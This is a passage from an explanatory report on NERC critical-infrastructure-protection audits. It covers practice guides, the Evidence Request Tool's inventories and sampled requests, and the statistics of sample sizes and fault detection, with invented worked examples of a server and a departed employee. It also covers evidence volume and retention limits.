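The verification steps are short, and some leave a great deal to the auditor's judgment. NERC and the regions add detail through Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program (CMEP) Practice Guides, which NERC describes as direction to its own and the regions' staff on how to carry out monitoring and enforcement. The guides are one of two kinds of guidance under a policy that NERC's board approved in November 2015. The other, Implementation Guidance, gives utilities examples of ways to comply with a standard.

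CIP-014, the standard on the physical security of key substations, shows why auditors may need more than a worksheet. Requirement R1 makes utilities assess which substations could destabilise the grid if an attacker disabled them, and a third party must verify the assessment. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP-014 Update* (2022) says the first worksheet's instructions presumed that auditors would rely on these verifications. The audit could therefore also miss an error that the verifier missed, and a substation left off the list would not be subject to the standard's later protection requirements.

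In November 2021 NERC and the regions published a Practice Guide on R1 that sends auditors into the assessment itself. The guide directs them to examine three things:

- whether the utility studied the right substations, including ones close to each other or with different owners
- whether its computer model of the grid was complete and used suitable assumptions, such as the level of demand
- whether its technical analysis covered the ways in which losing a substation could spread into a wider failure

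ReliabilityFirst reported in 2022 that the worksheet was being revised to remove "impediments to fair and consistent auditing" and let auditors use the guide. Until the worksheet changed, auditors could not make full use of the guide.

Practice Guides are public, so utilities can read them before an audit. One of them, NERC's *CMEP Practice Guide Deference for Implementation Guidance*, tells staff how to give deference to Implementation Guidance that a utility has followed and that NERC and the regions have endorsed. For CIP-014, the North American Transmission Forum, an industry group, wrote three such guidance documents, including one on the R1 assessment. A utility can prepare using both the industry's description of an acceptable method and the auditors' instructions for testing it.

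The guide on R1 did not change what R1 requires. CIP-014-3, which FERC approved in June 2022, kept the enforceable language of the previous version. A utility could therefore submit the same assessment in two successive audits, pass the first because a third party had verified it, and face questions about its grid model in the second.

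## The evidence request: inventories first, then records of sampled items

Auditors request the records that support the worksheet through the CIP Evidence Request Tool (ERT), an Excel workbook that the Regional Entity sends with the formal audit notice. The utility first fills in lists of the devices, people and other items that the standards cover. The auditors then choose items from those lists and ask for records about them.

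### Why the regions share one request

Each Regional Entity used to write its own request for information before an audit, so a company that operated in several regions had to answer several different ones. NERC describes the tool as a common request that makes the regions' audits more consistent and shows utilities in advance what evidence is useful. The first user guide appeared in December 2015. Alrich (2015) reports in *NERC Interprets CIP v5 (and 6)!* that NERC meant it to supplement the worksheets, which industry representatives had said lacked detail. Alrich also pointed out that anyone writing an evidence request for an ambiguous requirement has to take a position on what the requirement means. Utilities could therefore use the guide to learn how NERC interpreted the standards.

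A team from NERC and all the regions maintains the workbook and publishes a new version about once a year (Stuetzle, Bilheimer and Elie, 2023, *CIP ERT Overview and Lessons Learned*). NERC released version 10 on 6 February 2026 (Weishaar, 2026, *CIP Evidence Request Tool v10.0 Released*).

The regions still adapt the common version. MRO (2023) accepted inventories in other formats, added a request for the network settings of sampled devices, and told utilities to answer only the requests within the audit's scope. WECC wants utilities to fill in every inventory sheet for an enforceable standard, whatever the audit's scope. It uses the extra information to draw accurate samples and to review the utility's oversight plan after the audit.

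### Level 1 and Level 2

In the first round, Level 1, the utility supplies its policies, programmes and procedures for the requirements in scope and enters its inventories on 13 tabs of the workbook. The tabs cover devices, staff, sites, network and physical perimeters, temporary laptops and flash drives, protected information, discarded equipment, activations of the incident response plan, and purchases.

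Every audit includes four general requests, which cover technical exceptions, emergencies in which the utility set aside a CIP requirement, the tools it uses for compliance, and technologies that may pose a security risk.

The auditors then filter the tabs to find the items each Level 2 request can apply to, and select some of them. For example, one filter in NERC's *Evidence Request Tool (ERT) v4.0 to v4.5 Change List* (2020) picks out high- and medium-impact devices for which the utility has named no network perimeter. The next section covers how many items auditors select.

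In Level 2, the utility supplies records showing what it did about the selected items. Each request gives the items' index numbers and, where relevant, the dates the auditors chose. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool (ERT) V9 to V10 Change Notes* (2026) list separate columns for items and dates among the changes. If the date column is blank, the evidence must cover the whole audit period.

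Every request has an identifier. The one for patch records is CIP-007-6-R2-L2-01:

- CIP-007 is the standard, and 6 is its version.
- R2 is the requirement, on security patches.
- L2 means Level 2.
- 01 means the first Level 2 request for that requirement.

NERC added requests for the new virtualisation standards to version 10 of the evidence request before FERC had approved those standards. The requests use the label CIP-007-7, but the version that takes effect in 2028 is CIP-007-7.1, so the regions will have to reconcile the two.

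Auditors can ask for more evidence after Level 2. Stuetzle and colleagues describe a third round of requests in the Northeast, sent about two weeks after the Level 2 deadline. Utilities have two weeks to answer it, then a week to answer each of up to two further rounds. A utility whose first submission is unclear may therefore still be explaining it a month or more later.

### One server, from the inventory to the upload

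The server from the patching example, which runs grid-control software at a medium-impact control centre, would have a row on the Cyber Asset tab. The table shows some of that row's fields, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry | Meaning or use |
|---|---|---|
| ID | cc-app3 | Name by which other tabs and records refer to the server |
| Classification | BES Cyber Asset | Distinguishes it from, for example, a device that controls electronic access |
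| Impact rating | Medium | Helps decide which requests can apply |
| Perimeter (ESP ID) | CC-ESP1 | The protected network it sits in; must match an entry on the perimeter tab |
| IP address | 10.20.4.17 | Should fall within that perimeter's address range |
| External routable connectivity | TRUE | Systems outside the perimeter can reach it over a network |
| Interactive remote access | TRUE | Staff can log in from elsewhere |
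| Vendor remote access | TRUE | A supplier can reach it from elsewhere |
| Operating system | Windows Server 2022 | Points to one source of patches |
| Activation and deactivation dates | Blank | In service throughout the audit period |
| Exception and enforcement numbers | Blank | No technical exception or open violation |

The tab has no column for applications, so the auditors cannot see from this row that the server also runs software from a second vendor. They can learn this from the utility's record of patch sources and from the server's baseline configuration, which includes its installed software. Under NERC's *Evidence Request Tool (ERT) V5.0 to v6.0 Change List* (2022), the utility must identify patch sources in Level 1 for every updatable device that has one, whereas it previously did so in Level 2 for sampled devices only. In version 10, the auditors request the baseline configuration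 in production on a date they choose, or the most recent one.

In the hypothetical audit that opens on 1 March 2027, the auditors select this server and the months July to September. The utility then uploads the evaluations, installation records and mitigation plan for patches A to D.

NERC's *Evidence Request Tool (ERT) v3.0 to v4.0 Change List* (2020) added a request for proof that staff had checked for patches at least every 35 days, even when vendors released none.

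The utility also has to make the files understandable to someone who has never seen its systems. NERC's 2020 guidance recommends summarizing how the files fit together and having a colleague who knows the evidence less well read it first. ReliabilityFirst's *CIP Evidence Request Tool Tips and Reminders* (2023) tells utilities to name each Level 2 file after its request identifier, and asks for working spreadsheets, such as a patch tracker, in their original format instead of as PDFs. Auditors can sort and filter a spreadsheet to look for a late evaluation, which is much harder in a PDF.

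### One departed employee

The Personnel tab has a row for everyone who, during the audit period, had relevant electronic access, unescorted physical access, or access to sensitive information about high- or medium-impact systems. NERC calls this information BES Cyber System Information, and it could include a diagram of the control centre's network.

If a control-systems engineer left the utility on Friday 14 August 2026, his row would contain an ID, his name, employer and job title, and that date, with TRUE for all three kinds of access, FALSE for a transfer, and TRUE for a change in his access permissions. If he had moved to another department instead, the row would have the transfer date.

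One Level 2 request, as worded in NERC's *Evidence Request Tool (ERT) V7.0 to V8.1 Change List* (2024), requires the utility to show that it revoked his access to sensitive information by the end of the calendar day after his termination took effect. For this engineer, the deadline was the end of Saturday 15 August. The utility could upload the personnel department's notice of his departure and a log from the document system showing that an administrator disabled his account on Saturday morning. Requests under another requirement cover his electronic and physical access.

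The notice matters because the deadline depends on a date the utility entered in its own inventory. If a clerk had entered Monday 17 August, the day the paperwork was finished, an account disabled on Tuesday would appear to meet the deadline even though it was three days late. Auditors can catch this by comparing the inventory with the original notice, but only for the people they select.

An apparent error in the 2026 user guide could keep the engineer out of that selection. The field "Had BCSI Access" is meant to show whether departed staff had access to sensitive information, but NERC gives it the same description as the field before it, which covers electronic access to high-impact systems. A utility that followed the description would enter FALSE for the engineer, because his control centre is medium-impact. Auditors who built their selection from that field would miss his records. They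 could notice the problem by comparing that field with a separate column on the same tab, which covers access to sensitive information at any time in the audit period and would still be TRUE.

The tab is less useful to auditors for checking shared passwords, because its field for departed staff who used shared accounts covers only high-impact systems. If the engineer shared an administrator password with other engineers at this control centre, his row would not show that he knew it.

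### What the utility leaves out

Auditors choose samples from lists the utility compiled, so they cannot select a device it left out. ReliabilityFirst lists missing devices and people as common errors in the inventories it receives. If the utility adds them after the auditors have chosen a sample, the auditors have to reconsider their selection and may doubt the utility's internal controls. That doubt is reasonable, but it also gives a utility that finds an omission late a reason not to report it.

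A wrong entry in the inventory can keep a device out of a sample, just as a missing row can. In the 2022 version, the auditors drew their sample for one set of requests, on open network ports and other protections, only from devices marked as connected to a routable network. If the utility marked a connected device FALSE, the auditors could not sample it for that set. Fourteen of the sets in that version also excluded any device that the utility had retired during the audit period. If a server missed its security checks for two years and was retired a month before the audit, those requests would not have covered it, even though it was on the inventory.

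In its one request directly about what the inventory leaves out, CIP-002-R1-L1-07, NERC requires the utility to account for devices that it considered but did not identify as covered by the standards. The utility may answer by explaining its reasoning, and the region can then ask about particular devices. This can expose a bad judgement about a known device, but it does not help find a device that nobody at the utility knew about.

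For those, auditors have to compare the inventory with other evidence.

| Check | What it could reveal | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network diagrams | A device inside a perimeter with no row in the inventory | The utility draws them, possibly from the same inventory |
| Address ranges | A listed device outside its perimeter's range, or a network with no listed devices | A range includes unused addresses as well as those in use |
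| Scan results | A device that responds on the network but has no row | The utility runs the scans and may not cover the whole network |
| Firewall rules | Traffic allowed to an address that has no row | A rule may cover a whole range, and traffic inside the perimeter may never cross the firewall |
| Purchase and disposal lists | New or discarded equipment with no row | The utility compiles these lists too |
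| A walk through the site | Equipment in a rack with no row | It covers the rooms visited on that day, and virtual machines are invisible |

Version 10 has a stricter request for network diagrams, which must now identify every network device inside the perimeter as well as show how the utility's perimeters relate to one another. Stuetzle and colleagues list missing address ranges as a common error.

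Scans could be the most revealing check because their results can come from the network itself. But the standard allows many vulnerability assessments to be done on paper, and the 2022 request asks for assessments that apply to sampled devices. An auditor who receives only the pages about those devices would not see an unlisted device elsewhere in the results. A full scan report would be better evidence that the inventory is complete.

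#### A missing management controller

Many servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or reconfigure the server remotely, even when its operating system is not running. Someone who controls the management controller may be able to control the server. The controller also has its own firmware, which needs separate patches. Since 2020, NERC has told utilities to list these controllers on the Cyber Asset tab.

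Suppose the utility lists the server cc-app3 but forgets its controller, at 10.20.4.117. That address is within the perimeter's declared range, 10.20.0.0/16, but the range contains 65,536 addresses and nothing marks this one as in use. The network settings that MRO requests from sampled devices would normally show the server's connections but not the controller's. The utility might also leave the controller off its diagram if it reads "network devices" to mean only switches, routers and firewalls.

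A scan of the whole range would probably find the controller, and an auditor might also find it by asking why a second network cable ran into the back of the server. Otherwise, the auditors could find every patch record for cc-app3 in order while the controller ran firmware that nobody had updated for years. They would have no row for the controller, so they would have no reason to request its patch records.

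### Low-impact devices

The tab for low-impact systems is optional because CIP-002 does not require a list of them. It has only nine fields, which do not include network address or operating system.

Auditors can still select low-impact sites. The tab for sites shows which ones contain low-impact systems, whether those systems are reachable from outside over a routable network, and whether vendors have remote access to the site. For a low-impact substation, an auditor could therefore ask how the utility cuts off a vendor's connection, but could not tell from the inventory how many devices the vendor could reach.

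If a utility wrongly rates a control centre low, its servers therefore move from a mandatory inventory to an optional one. Auditors have a partial safeguard in Level 1. In the 2020 version, the region asked for evidence of whether any control centre not already rated high reached the 1,500 MW threshold for a medium rating. However, the sum would still be wrong if the list of generators omitted small sources, as in the cases FERC staff found.

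### Where the evidence goes

The regions manage audits in Align, NERC's online compliance system. Since version 8.1 of the workbook, Align has held the deadlines and the utility's written responses, but the evidence files go in a separate system, the ERO Secure Evidence Locker. For each request, the workbook generates a reference number that links an uploaded file to the audit, the standard and the requirement.

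ReliabilityFirst's *Align Registered Entity Training Deck Master v2* (2023) describes the locker's protections. The locker encrypts files immediately on submission, keeps each utility's files apart, and has no connection to other systems. Auditors analyse the files in isolated environments that NERC discards afterwards. Nobody extracts the evidence or backs it up, and NERC destroys it on a schedule. Texas RE adds that users must log in with multi-factor authentication, and that each utility's compliance contact approves access for its own staff.

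These precautions protect information that would help an attacker. The Cyber Asset tab alone would give an intruder the addresses of a control centre's servers, their operating systems, which ones vendors can reach from outside, and which have technical exceptions or open violations. The Personnel tab would supply the names, employers and job titles of people with access, which would help in writing convincing fraudulent emails. A mitigation plan could identify a known flaw and how long it would remain unpatched. NERC gave a similar reason when it announced the funding in *FERC Issues Letter Order Approving Financing for ERO Secure Evidence Locker Development*, warning of attackers seeking information they could use to compromise the grid.

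NERC acknowledges in the 2026 guide that network addresses are extremely sensitive but says auditors need them. A utility can supply them through the ERO locker, through its own locker if the region has approved it, or through a separate exception process. Auditors also have to keep sensitive details out of their questions. NAES, a company that provides services to power plants, quotes NERC's example of an auditor who asks about line 222 of a firewall file without repeating the addresses or ports on that line, so the question alone would reveal little about the network.

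The locker has also changed how auditors handle the most sensitive evidence. CIP-014, the standard on key substations, once had a special provision on the confidentiality of its evidence. NERC argued that the provision hindered effective monitoring, according to FERC's 2022 order on the standard, and that the locker let it treat this evidence like any other, according to FERC's *60-day notice*. Even so, in 2023 the Northeast's auditors let utilities choose whether to upload their CIP-014 files, show them on a system where auditors could read them directly, or let auditors log in to a remote desktop.

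A shared locker holds evidence from many utilities, so a successful attack on it could expose more than an attack on any one of them, although the separation between utilities should limit the damage. Destroying the files may leave later reviewers unable to re-examine what the auditors saw. NAES reports a two-year limit for evidence submitted about a possible violation. If the utility owns the locker, its evidence stays out of the central store, but the region must rely on the utility to keep the files available and unaltered while the auditors work.

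## Sampling: how many items are checked and what a clean sample shows

Once a utility has returned its inventories, the auditors decide how many devices, people and dates to ask about, and which ones. NERC's *ERO Sampling Handbook* (2015) describes several ways of choosing the items and contains a table of sample sizes, the largest of which is 33, even for a utility with many thousands of devices. A sample of that size with no faults is good evidence that a fault is not widespread, but very little evidence that no device has it.

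### Table A

NERC's Sample Table A covers groups of equipment, individual items, and sites that auditors visit in person.

| What the auditors are sampling | Size of the population | Items to sample |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, such as substations, power plants or network perimeters | 1 to 8 | All |
| | 9 or more | 8 |
| Individual items, such as relays, routers, firewalls, outages or line ratings | 1 to 9 | All |
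| | 10 to 19 | 9 |
| | 20 to 40 | 16 |
| | 41 to 100 | 23 |
| | 101 to 1,000 | 29 |
| | 1,001 or more | 33 |
| Sites to visit | 1 to 4 | All |
| | 5 or more | 4, or fewer if distance or time requires |

The sample sizes for individual items apply whether auditors draw from a complete list or from within groups they have already selected. The sample grows only slightly with the population. A utility with 10,000 devices supplies records for 33 of them, compared with 29 for a utility with 1,000.

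These numbers date from 2015, and NERC reprinted them unchanged in the 2020 edition of its *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Manual*. In its 2026 user guide for CIP evidence requests, NERC tells audit teams to choose samples according to that manual. NERC has since issued version 8, which ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP February 2026 Update Letter* (2026) announced, and version 9. Any revision since 2020 could have changed the sample sizes, so a utility preparing for an audit should check the current edition.

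Auditors may sample fewer items than the table specifies if the utility's risk assessment or internal controls justify it, provided they record the reason in their working papers. If a company operates in several regions, the handbook leaves those regions to agree whether to take 33 items from each region or 33 from the whole company. For a company with 1,500 devices in each of three regions, the sample would be either 99 devices or 33.

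### Drawing in two stages, and visiting sites

When equipment is spread over many sites, auditors can select the sites first and then the devices within them. Suppose a utility has 100 substations with ten devices in each. The auditors select eight substations at random. These contain 80 devices, for which the table gives a sample of 23. The auditors collect no records from the other 92 substations. The standards organisation ASTM (2013) calls this multi-stage sampling.

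The method suits equipment that has no central list, because the utility has to compile device lists for only eight substations. It saves less work in a CIP audit, where the utility must already list every high- and medium-impact device. In NERC's worked example for CIP-007, auditors draw a single sample from that inventory.

Site visits are even more limited, with a maximum of four sites under the sampling table. Auditors may pick sites for convenience, such as substations within 60 miles of an office or other base. At each site, they prefer to choose the equipment they examine at random. Their observations can be the most direct evidence in the audit, but they cover only the sites visited. A substation outside the chosen radius will not be visited in any audit unless the auditors change their criterion.

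### Ways of choosing the items

When auditors want to draw a conclusion about devices they did not examine, how they choose the sample matters more than its size. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Sampling Design* reserves "probability sample" for a selection determined entirely by random numbers. Three of the methods in NERC's handbook can meet that description.

In simple random sampling, every possible set of 29 devices has the same chance of selection. Regional auditors can draw the sample with RAT-STATS, a program that auditors at the US Department of Health and Human Services developed, which selects devices using a starting number called a seed. As long as the auditors keep the seed confidential, a utility cannot work out in advance which devices they will pick, so it has a reason to keep good records for all of them.

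Auditors can also have the program select spare devices to replace any whose evidence is "not applicable or available". Replacing a device is harmless if the requirement does not apply to it. But if the utility has no patch records for a server that should have them, the missing records may be a violation of the requirement, and replacing the server would remove it from the sample.

Stratified sampling divides the population into categories and samples each one separately. If 20 of a utility's 1,000 devices are firewalls, a simple random sample of 29 has a 55% chance of containing none. If the auditors treat firewalls as their own category, the table calls for checking 16 of the 20 firewalls and 29 of the other 980 devices. To estimate the fault rate for all 1,000, the auditors then have to weight the results, because they have checked 80% of the firewalls and 3% of the other devices.

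In systematic sampling, auditors start at a random point in a list and take items at a fixed interval. NERC warns that this can fail when the list has a repeating pattern. For example, a utility might have 29 substations with ten devices each, and its inventory might list the firewall first at every substation. To sample 29 of the 290 devices, auditors would take every tenth one. If they started at the third row, they would get the third device from each substation and no firewalls.

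The other two methods do not support a claim about the whole population. In judgmental sampling, auditors pick items that pose more risk or have caused trouble before. NERC states that this deliberately biases the sample, so the results "cannot be extrapolated to the larger population". A judgmental sample can still prove a breach, because one late patch evaluation is a breach however the auditors found it.

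Attribute-based sampling sets the sample size by how often a control is performed. A daily task happens about 30 times a month, so auditors check 30 instances. For an automated control, such as a password setting, they may check one. This assumes that the control behaves the same way every time, which would have been false for patch A. Checking one successful installation on another server would not have revealed the problem.

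Under Table A, auditors may select items from a complete list either at random or by judgment. If they check 29 of 1,000 devices and find no faults, the result supports a conclusion about the other 971 only if they selected the 29 at random. The working papers have to show which method the auditors used. Even a random sample represents only the devices on the utility's inventory.

NERC also allows auditors to use one sample of devices for many requirements, including those on patches, open ports, logs and recovery plans. The utility then has fewer devices to document, and the auditors learn more about each one. But if a neglected server is outside the sample, none of these checks will cover it. If one server among 1,000 breached five requirements, a shared sample of 29 would include it 2.9% of the time. Five separate samples of 29 would include it at least once about 14% of the time, but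 the utility might have to produce records for up to 145 devices.

### The chance of catching a fault

Suppose a utility has N devices, d of them are faulty, and the auditors select n at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways of choosing n items from N. A sample that misses every faulty device must come entirely from the N − d good ones, so there are C(N − d, n) samples of that kind. All samples are equally likely, so the chance that the auditors catch at least one faulty device is:

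P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

When only one device is faulty, the formula reduces to n/N, the share of devices the auditors check. The table gives the results for a sample of 29 from 1,000 devices.

| Faulty devices out of 1,000 | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 13.7% |
| 10 | 25.6% |
| 50 | 77.9% |
| 100 | 95.5% |

If a utility neglects a tenth of its devices, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them, but a utility that neglects a single device will probably pass repeated audits. If that device remained neglected through three audits, each with a new random sample, it would have about an 8% chance of being sampled at least once.

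To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten faulty devices, the auditors would need to sample 258 of the 1,000. If only one device were faulty, they would need to sample 950, which is nearly as much work as checking them all.

The formula also assumes that the auditors recognise the fault in every faulty device they select, but they might miss it on the server without patch A. The percentages are therefore upper limits for a random sample of this size.

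#### When the draw has two stages

The utility with 100 substations also has 1,000 devices. If one device is faulty, the auditors catch it only if they select its substation and then select the device from the 80 at the eight chosen substations:

8/100 × 23/80 = 2.3%

That is only slightly worse than 2.9% for a single draw of 29. The difference becomes much larger when the faults are concentrated in one place. Suppose ten devices are faulty, and compare three cases:

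| Sampling method and location of the ten faults | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| One draw of 29 from all 1,000 devices, faults anywhere | 26% |
| Two stages, one fault at each of ten substations | 21% |
| Two stages, all ten faults at one substation | 8% |

In the last case, the auditors almost always find a fault if they choose the neglected substation, but they choose it only 8% of the time. The two-stage method is weakest when faults are concentrated at one site like this. The pattern is realistic, since the same crew often maintains everything at a site and may ignore the procedures throughout.

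#### When the audit also samples dates

Auditors may ask for a device's records from selected dates instead of the whole audit period. Suppose they select 29 of 1,000 servers and examine three months out of 36, as they did for the server in the patching example. If one server missed its evaluation in one month of the three years, the chance that the audit checks that server in that month is 29/1,000 × 3/36, or about one in 400. Sampling months matters less when a fault lasts longer. If a server went without patches for the whole period, any month would show the fault, so checking three months would be as likely to reveal it as checking all 36.

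NERC's handbook also has auditors decide how to sample when an audit period spans two versions of a standard. They can sample from both periods, or skip the older one if the new version covers the same duties. If they skip it, the sample can't reveal a lapse that ended before the new version took effect. Some older requirements also limit what auditors can sample because they obliged utilities to keep data for only 90 days.

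### What "95% ± 10%" means

A note below Table A gives its confidence factor as "95% +/- 10% error". A reader who knows opinion polls would take this to mean that the fault rate in the sample is within ten percentage points of the true rate, 95 times out of 100. The usual formula for the sample size that this requires is:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the true fault rate, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives the largest sample when half the devices are faulty. With p = 0.5 and e = 0.1, it gives about 96 items, or 88 after adjusting for a population of 1,000. At the same fault rate, a sample of 29 would give a margin of about 18 points instead of 10. The table's claim is therefore wrong if auditors take it to cover every possible fault rate.

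The claim makes more sense if the auditors expect few faults. The handbook's form for recording samples has a default expected fault rate of 0.5%. At rates that low, the useful question is how high the fault rate could be if the auditors find no faults. If a tenth of the items in a large population are faulty, the chance that 29 random items are all good is 0.9^29, or 4.7%. With 28 items it is 5.2%. So 29 is the smallest sample with at least a 95% chance of revealing a fault at that 10% fault rate.

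US environmental rules use the same reasoning and the same sample size. The table in the *Representative samples* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a sample of 29 items for any population of 66 or more. The rule's stated assumptions are 95% confidence, an expected error rate of zero, and a maximum tolerable error rate of 10%.

NERC says its confidence factor applies to the smallest population in each range. To check this, the next table gives the chance of catching at least one faulty item at both ends of each range, assuming about a tenth of the items are faulty.

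| Range | Sample | Smallest population | Largest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 | 9 | 90.0% (1 faulty of 10) | 73.7% (2 of 19) |
| 20 to 40 | 16 | 96.8% (2 of 20) | 88.4% (4 of 40) |
| 41 to 100 | 23 | 97.0% (4 of 41) | 93.7% (10 of 100) |
| 101 to 1,000 | 29 | 97.2% (10 of 101) | 95.5% (100 of 1,000) |
| 1,001 or more | 33 | 97.1% (100 of 1,001) | No upper limit |

The table meets the 95% target at the bottom of each range, except in the first row. It falls furthest short for small populations near the top of their range. If a utility has 19 firewalls and two are faulty, a sample of nine misses both about a quarter of the time. The environmental rule would require checking all 19. Checking the other ten adds little work to an audit, so auditors have good reason to exceed NERC's sample size here.

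The handbook's terms add some confusion. Its glossary defines a 10% "precision band" as plus or minus five percentage points, but the note below the table gives plus or minus ten. The form for recording samples lists a 10% margin of error and a 10% precision range, as if an auditor could use both. Under the poll-style formula, a five-point margin would require about 384 items if half the population were faulty.

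Auditors could avoid the ambiguity by stating their conclusion as an upper limit. If they select 29 of 1,000 devices at random and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that no more than 96 are faulty. At the handbook's default rate of 0.5%, the utility would have five faulty devices, and a sample of 29 would miss all of them about 86% of the time.

A sample is most likely to miss a fault that affects only one device, but one unpatched server that is reachable from outside may be enough to let an intruder in. An intruder who can scan the network may find that server by examining every device that responds. How far the intruder could get from there depends on the utility's other defences, which a patching sample does not test.

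### Risk-based selection, expansion and the utility's own checks

Auditors can improve on these odds by checking the devices where a fault would do the most damage. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 devices are servers that vendors can reach remotely, and the inventory marks them correctly. If one of those servers is faulty, a random sample of 23 from the 50 would catch it 46% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary sample from all 1,000 devices. Auditors could also check all 50. NERC recommends starting with a random sample and adding items that auditors select using their judgment.

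This reply is strong when the auditors know which devices matter. It is weaker if an intruder can start from an unremarkable device and move through the network. A server whose remote access is recorded incorrectly in the inventory would also be left among the 950 unchecked devices.

Risk assessments can reduce the size of a sample as well as guide which items are chosen. If a region judged a utility's controls to be strong and reduced the sample from 29 to ten, the chance of catching at least one of 100 faulty devices would fall from 95.5% to 65%. NERC acknowledges in the handbook that a smaller sample lowers confidence.

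Auditors can also expand the sample when they find a problem. Under the handbook, they decide whether the results justify checking more items and record the basis for expanding. One late patch evaluation could therefore lead them to ask for records from many more servers. The handbook does not set the size of the expansion, and a small one may reveal little more. If ten of 1,000 devices are faulty and the first sample contains one of them, a second sample of 29 from the remaining devices has only about a 24% chance of containing another. Auditors who want to know how far the problem extends would do better to ask the utility to check every device and then verify the results.

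Expanding the sample cannot help when the first sample is clean, because the auditors then have no reason to expand it. If one device among 1,000 is faulty, this happens 97.1% of the time. Expansion is most useful for measuring a problem already found in the first sample.

The most important reply is that the utility has other checks besides the audit. Software can compare all 1,000 devices with the utility's patch records every month, and could find the one server that the auditors would almost certainly miss. According to ReliabilityFirst, NERC's *ERO Enterprise Guide for Internal Controls*, published by February 2026, covers how NERC and the regions understand, assess and monitor such controls.

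Auditors still need evidence that the utility's check works. They can compare the software's results with the actual state of 29 randomly chosen servers. As with any sample of 29, finding no errors shows only that the software is probably wrong about fewer than a tenth of the servers. A better, more direct test would be to leave a patch off a test server on purpose and see whether the software reports it.

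If a utility has also sampled its own records, NERC allows auditors to consider that work when they choose their approach. Before relying on it, they must verify that the sampling was unbiased, independent, complete, statistically based and well documented, because a utility has a reason to choose the servers with good records. If the utility checked every device, it had no sample to choose, but auditors must still establish that it ran the check throughout the audit period and fixed the problems it found.

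## Proving every instance of a control

If a utility has 1,000 devices, it must keep patch records for all of them, although NERC's sampling table has auditors check only 29. The duty applies to every device in its scope and every 35-day cycle, so a late evaluation on one server is a breach even if auditors never select that server. The utility must also prove its own compliance. Folkerth, in *CIP low impact from the ground up*, a column of non-binding advice from ReliabilityFirst, reminds utilities that this burden applies in spot checks and self-certifications as well as audits. FERC wrote in its 2026 order on virtualisation that auditors rely on a company's documentation to determine compliance.

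A utility learns which devices the auditors have chosen about 90 days before the audit opens, when nearly all the cycles under review are over. If it kept records for only 950 of its 1,000 devices, a random sample of 29 would include at least one undocumented device 78% of the time.

Staff also have to record a lot about each task. Folkerth lists ten questions that a good record may answer, including who did the work, when, on which equipment, who authorised it and whether anyone reviewed the result. For a Windows patch, he suggests keeping dated lists of the installed updates from before and after the installation.

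### Counting the instances

Three years contain 31 full cycles of 35 days, so a utility with 1,000 updatable devices has about 31,000 device reviews to prove, one for each device in each cycle. Other time limits in the standards add to this total. The table below applies some of them to an invented utility where 500 people have access to protected systems, 60 of them leave during the three years, and 200 of the 1,000 devices are in high-impact systems.

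| Duty | Time limit | Calculation | Instances in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate new patches (CIP-007 Part 2.2) | Every 35 days | 31 × 1,000 devices | 31,000 |
| Check that everyone with access has an authorisation on record (CIP-004 Part 4.2) | Every calendar quarter | 12 × 500 people | 6,000 |
| Check that each person's electronic privileges are correct and necessary (CIP-004 Part 4.3) | Every 15 calendar months | 2 × 500 people | 1,000 |
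| Remove a departing person's remote access and unescorted physical access (CIP-004 Part 5.1) | Within 24 hours | 60 departures | 60 |
| Review a summary or sample of security logs, high impact only (CIP-007 Part 4.4) | Every 15 days | 73 × 200 devices | 14,600 |
| Total | | | 52,660 |

The total leaves out patch installations, mitigation plans, configuration changes, training and many other duties. If auditors sampled 29 devices, they would read the evidence for 899 of the 31,000 patch reviews over the whole period, or for 87 if they asked for only three months.

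The utility might support the whole table with about 770 records instead of 52,660 separate documents, as long as an auditor can trace any one device or person through them. If its devices draw their patches from 20 sources, staff perform 620 source evaluations in the three years, and one evaluation can cover hundreds of servers. One export from a personnel system can support a quarterly check of all 500 people. But when records are shared, one oversight can cause many failures. If staff forgot a source for one cycle and 400 servers depended on it, the utility would have missed 400 device reviews.

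Revocations can't be grouped in this way, because every departure has its own deadline. The control-systems engineer in the earlier example left on Friday 14 August 2026. If the utility terminated his employment at 4 p.m., it had until 4 p.m. on Saturday to remove his remote access and his ability to enter secured areas alone. A record showing only that an administrator disabled his badge on 15 August would not show whether the utility met the deadline. The utility needs records of the time of the termination and the time of each removal.

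### How long the evidence must last

NERC's CIP-007-6 requires utilities to keep evidence of compliance for three calendar years. A utility that has breached a requirement must keep the related information for three years or until it has fixed the problem and the regional entity has approved the work, whichever is longer.

Three years of records may not reach back to the previous audit. When they don't, a clause in CIP-007-6 and other NERC standards lets auditors ask for other evidence that the utility complied for the whole time since that audit. FERC quotes the clause in a paperwork filing that covers INT-006-5, a standard on transfers of power between areas, under which companies keep some evidence for only three months plus the current month. A power plant owner with six years between audits could discard its first-year patch records on schedule and still face questions about that year,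 so keeping everything since the last audit is safer.

Auditors do not always review evidence from the full period, although the utility's duty covers all of it. NERC's 2015 sampling handbook told them to focus on the most recent two years where a standard sets no retention period, unless that left too few records or the first samples showed irregularities. For standards that require a current procedure, they were to focus on the version in force and its revision history. For standards that set an interval between tests, they were to look at the latest full set of test records and evidence of the interval before it.

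#### Logs that the utility may delete after 90 days

Security logs have a much shorter retention period. The rule, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CIP-007-6 4.3*, requires utilities to keep the relevant event logs for at least the last 90 consecutive days, where technically feasible. These logs record events such as failed log-ins and detections of malicious code. Keeping three years of them could be expensive because computers generate so many, but 90 days covers only about 8% of a three-year audit period.

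In the hypothetical audit that opens on 1 March 2027, the auditors send their selections on 1 December 2026 and ask about July to September. A utility that deletes logs after exactly 90 days would have none from before 2 September. If it had stopped deleting when the formal notice arrived on 1 November, its logs would go back to 3 August. Either way, it could not produce the July logs, and it would have broken no rule by deleting them.

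Auditors can still test the earlier period indirectly.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The logs that remain | Devices recorded events during the last 90 days | Anything earlier |
| The setting for how long the system keeps logs, and records of changes to it | The system was set to keep logs for at least 90 days throughout | Whether every device was sending its logs |
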